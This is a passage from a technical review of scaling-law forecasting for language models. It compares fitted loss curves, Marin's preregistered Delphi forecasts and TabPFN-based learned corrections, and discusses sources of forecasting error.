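| Most compute at each ratio | Videau and colleagues | 2.34% | 0.80% |
| Top tenth by compute | *Practical Scaling Laws* | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Farseer's law looks worse than the additive surface in the first two tests and about three times better in the others. The optimiser is the most likely cause of this inconsistency. Videau and colleagues repeated their fits on five subsets of the data, and for the runs with more data the standard deviation of the error was 1.36 percentage points for Farseer's law and 0.08 for the additive surface. They tried several optimisers, including Farseer's own fitting code, without getting a much better fit. When they fitted the law to a smaller set of runs with about a tenth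 of the compute, its error on the runs with more data fell from 4.13% to 2.52%. Removing data should not normally improve a fit, so the optimiser had probably settled on poor parameters when fitting the full set.

Other differences come from the kind of prediction being tested. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, M4 and BNSL have errors of about 7% on the Chinchilla runs and 10% on the Farseer grid. Model size and data varied separately in these runs, but both curves use a single variable other than model size, so they could not distinguish small models from large ones. On frontier points, compute determines model size, so this handicap disappears and these results are not evidence against using BNSL or M4 there.

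How well each curve predicts the Chinchilla runs can depend a lot on which runs are held out. With the top tenth by compute held out, the bounded form had an error of 0.8%, against 2.3% for the additive surface, and UNSL had a similar advantage in its own test. Videau and colleagues found that Skaling did about as well as the additive surface on the same collection. Skaling's exponent k was 0.77 to 0.90 there and on a grid of models trained on code, which is close to 1, where Skaling becomes the additive surface.

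None of these papers tests UNSL, Skaling and the bounded form on the same split. On the Farseer grid, Skaling and the bounded form each have an error of about half a percent, but these errors come from different runs and use different metrics, so they don't show which curve is better.

### How much it matters that researchers test their own curves

Researchers who propose a curve tend to choose data that shows why it is needed. *Practical Scaling Laws* adds a term for overfitting, and its own four experiments train models repeatedly on the same examples. Skaling's advantage is largest for models with far too much or too little data for their size. These choices are reasonable, but they raise the win rate above what a developer with ordinary, well-balanced runs should expect. Researchers also know their own formula best and are more likely to notice when its fit has gone wrong than when a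 rival's has.

The papers do report results that go against their own laws. In the paper that proposes it, the bounded form came only fourth of six on the high-compute runs of TinyStories, the one language dataset with training runs made for that paper. Its RMSLE was 0.183, compared with 0.079 for the version of Chinchilla's surface for repeated data. Findings that favour a law from another paper, such as the low error of Farseer's law in *Practical Scaling Laws*, are also more convincing.

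Videau and colleagues found that near the best ratio of data to parameters (10 to 40 tokens per parameter), saturating power laws fitted to one ratio at a time slightly beat their own formula, Skaling. This is their most important result for a frontier. The additive surface had its largest error, 3.47%, in the same range. It also implies a saturating frontier, but runs with extreme ratios had shifted its constants away from the values that suit balanced runs. A saturating power law can therefore work well on frontier points even when the surface that implies it extrapolates badly.

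Skaling's record on the largest runs is mixed. Videau and colleagues held out seven Farseer runs of 2.3 to 25 billion parameters, which used larger models and more data than the runs used for fitting. The three laws were essentially tied on these runs, with errors of 2.31% for Skaling, 2.43% for Farseer's law and 2.46% for the additive surface. But on the three runs at 10^22 FLOPs in Videau and colleagues' own grid, Skaling was seven times more accurate than the additive surface.

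They also refitted the laws to an L-shaped set of runs, made up of the smallest models at every amount of data and every model size at the smallest amounts of data. On their own grid, this raised the additive surface's error on the three large runs from 5.17% to 14.63%, but raised Skaling's only from 0.70% to 1.15%. Sparse pilot runs like these save a lot of compute, provided that the surface has the right form. On the seven large Farseer runs, Skaling's error fell from 2.31% to 1.51%, which suggests that it too fails to capture something in the full grid.

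### A frontier of tabular models

*Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) directly tests a saturating power law on a lower envelope, though outside language modelling. It studies small versions of TabPFN, a network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. TabPFN is trained on synthetic tables, but users apply it to real ones.

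The researchers made 6,075 training runs with budgets of up to 10^16 FLOPs. They fitted saturating power laws to the Pareto set of all runs and checkpoints, one for the loss on synthetic tables and one for the loss on real tables, and then trained 45 more models at 10^17 FLOPs. On synthetic tables, the curve predicted a loss of 0.769 and the best model reached 0.770. On real tables, the curve predicted 0.289, but the best loss was 0.309, an error of 6.5%. Both curves had fit the original points well, with R² values of 0.997 and 0.986 respectively.

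The researchers made 4,050 runs at 10^13 FLOPs but searched much less thoroughly at 10^17, so the true frontier there may be lower than the best loss they observed. But a less thorough search should have raised the loss on synthetic tables too, and the forecast for those tables was almost exact. At least part of the error therefore probably comes from moving from synthetic to real tables. A developer who cares about the loss on some other kind of text faces the same problem, and needs a separate frontier and test for that text.

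The same study has an example in which held-out error alone would have picked the wrong curve. When the researchers kept only the models trained on one wide range of table sizes, accuracy on real tables (measured by ROC AUC, for which 1 is perfect) stayed flat at first, jumped, and then improved slowly. They tried several formulas on this frontier and reported three:

| Formula | Fitting error (RMSE) | Error on later points (MAE) | Largest excess over the frontier of all models |
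|---|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 0.0140 | 0.024 | +0.008 |
| Power law plus an S-curve | 0.0048 | 0.004 | +0.030 |
| Two S-curves | 0.0038 | 0.008 | −0.002 |

The second formula predicted later points best, but the study used the third. The models behind these fits are a subset of all the models in the study, so the frontier of the whole collection is a limit that their frontier cannot exceed. The second formula eventually rises well above that limit. The limit is also extrapolated, but the excess of 0.030 is several times the difference in held-out error. When a frontier has to obey a known limit, a forecaster can check the fitted curve against that limit far beyond the last trained model.

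### Forecasts fixed in advance

The longest successful extrapolation here comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in public. Its Delphi suite has 88 runs that share one recipe. Of these, 81 are small, with budgets from 3×10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOPs, and seven are larger. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of the small runs, reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss. That run trained 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens using 10^23 FLOPs, 333 times the compute of the largest small run.

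Marin also registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The team predicted a loss of 2.252 before launch, and the run finished with a lower one. A lower loss is better, but the forecast was still wrong, and a second run beating its forecast would suggest that the curve is too pessimistic.

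The particle-physics study *Predict before you train* made forecasts accurate to within 0.66% at distances of up to 113, even though its fit barely determined the floor. A forecast can evidently be accurate despite an uncertain floor when the exponent compensates for it over the distance extrapolated.

### Six methods on the same Delphi runs

Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, used several methods to predict the seven larger Delphi runs from the 81 small ones. The errors are average absolute differences in nats, measured on Paloma, a collection of test texts.

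| Method | Mean error on the seven larger runs |
|---|---|
| Language model fine-tuned to predict training results | 0.204 |
| Additive surface | 0.149 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.128 |
| TabPFN | 0.053 |
| Marin's earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| Additive surface corrected by TabPFN | 0.009 |

Every method predicted the same runs, but the largest error was more than 20 times the smallest. The additive surface was off by 0.149 nats on average, too much for most decisions about a large model. The layout of the pilot runs may partly explain this error. The model on Marin's card has, as its name indicates, 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion training tokens, or about one token per parameter, and runs so far from the optimum can distort an additive surface. Mlodozeniec and Frei had already found that very different surfaces fit the 81 small Delphi runs about equally well.

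The winning method, a learned correction, works in three steps:

1. Fit an additive surface to the small runs and subtract its predictions from their losses.
2. Give TabPFN a table of the small runs' settings and residuals, and ask it for the residual of a larger run.
3. Add this residual to the surface's prediction for the larger run.

TabPFN needs no retraining for this because it treats the table as a set of examples. The table contains only small runs, so the correction must come from a pattern in their residuals. A forecaster who had plotted those residuals might therefore have seen that the surface was failing.

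The corrected surface has the lower average error, but Marin's forecast was about six times closer on the largest run, which was the hardest to predict. Six of the seven runs have budgets of 10^21 or 10^22 FLOPs, where the corrected surface missed by only 0.005 and 0.006 nats. On the seventh, at 10^23 FLOPs, it missed by 0.032 nats. Marin's forecast for that run was within 0.2%, or about 0.005 nats for a loss between 2 and 3.

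Marin's success at 10^23 may also be partly luck. If its mean error over all seven runs was 0.018 and its error on the largest was 0.005, its errors on the other six averaged about 0.020. This assumes that both sources scored the same forecast on the same test loss. Forecasts should not become more accurate as they extrapolate further, so 0.020 is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy than 0.005. An error of 0.020 would still be good at this distance.

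The two forecasts are also different kinds of evidence, because Marin registered its prediction before the result existed, while Li and Liu chose their method when the losses of all 88 runs were already public.

### What learned corrections add

Li and Liu's results on other collections of runs suggest that learned corrections help most within the range of the data. On a set of Marin runs with varied optimiser settings, the correction reduced the error from 0.0285 to 0.0080 for model sizes within that range, but only from 0.0205 to 0.0178 for larger models. On StepLaw, a collection of runs with many learning rates and batch sizes, the gain was almost fourfold within the range and about 12% for larger models.

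Information about tuning helped more. Li and Liu estimated the best learning rate and batch size at each scale, then gave TabPFN each StepLaw run's distance from those values. This reduced the error on larger models from 0.0227 to 0.0161. A learned correction can therefore account for mistuned runs, unlike a curve that depends only on compute.

A forecaster can also update a prediction while the large run is under way. In August 2026, Marin was training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. Li and Liu froze a forecast after 3.84% of the training, using four smaller runs and the large run's first five test results. The forecast's average error over the next 14 results was 0.022 nats, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official curve, a saturating power law with its floor fixed at 1.5.

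Nearly all of that advantage came from giving TabPFN the start of the run. Without those five results, its error was 0.079, worse than the official curve's. The 14 results also come from a single run. Li and Liu's 90% interval contained all of them, but for the end of training it ran from 1.85 to 2.46 nats, too wide to be of much use. By 24 September the public log listed the run as crashed, with the last scored result at 14.6% of training, so the forecast for the finished model remained untested.

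Across the seven larger Delphi runs, using results from the first 20% of training cut the average error in forecasting the rest of the loss curve by 56%, but the forecast improved for only four of the seven.

### One recipe, one kind of data

The successful language-model forecasts have a lot in common. Marin kept the architecture, optimiser and shape of the learning-rate schedule the same across the Delphi suite, and its largest run had 24 tokens per parameter, close to the usual optimum. The pilot runs also covered two orders of magnitude in compute, and the top of that range seems to matter considerably. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* predicts the results of midtraining, a later phase of training, for the Delphi models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs. Its predictions get worse without the pilot runs at 3×10^20, and the fit collapses when more of the largest budgets are left out.

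A change of data between the pilots and the large run would be a much harder test. Li and Liu used DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 data mixtures, to predict the losses of models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters from smaller ones. TabPFN's average error was 0.018 when its inputs identified each model's mixture and 0.112 when they did not. Every mixture had also appeared among the smaller models, so even the lower error was not measured on a new mixture. These results are only a rough measure of the risk, since the 25 mixtures may differ more than two versions of one developer's dataset would, but an unplanned change of data could easily affect a prediction more than the choice between any two reasonable curves.

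The same caution applies to a new optimiser or architecture, or to a shortage of fresh text that forces the developer to repeat data. The pilot runs don't reflect such a change, so choosing a better curve cannot correct for it. The developer has to rerun some of the pilots with the change in place and measure how far the frontier moves.

Marin also predicts Delphi's benchmark scores, including MMLU and two tests of programming and mathematics. These forecasts need a further step that the 0.2% figure does not cover. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the scaling law predicts a smooth quantity, such as the probability the model gives to each answer, and an S-curve fitted to other developers' models converts it into a score. That conversion could introduce error even if the loss forecast were perfect.
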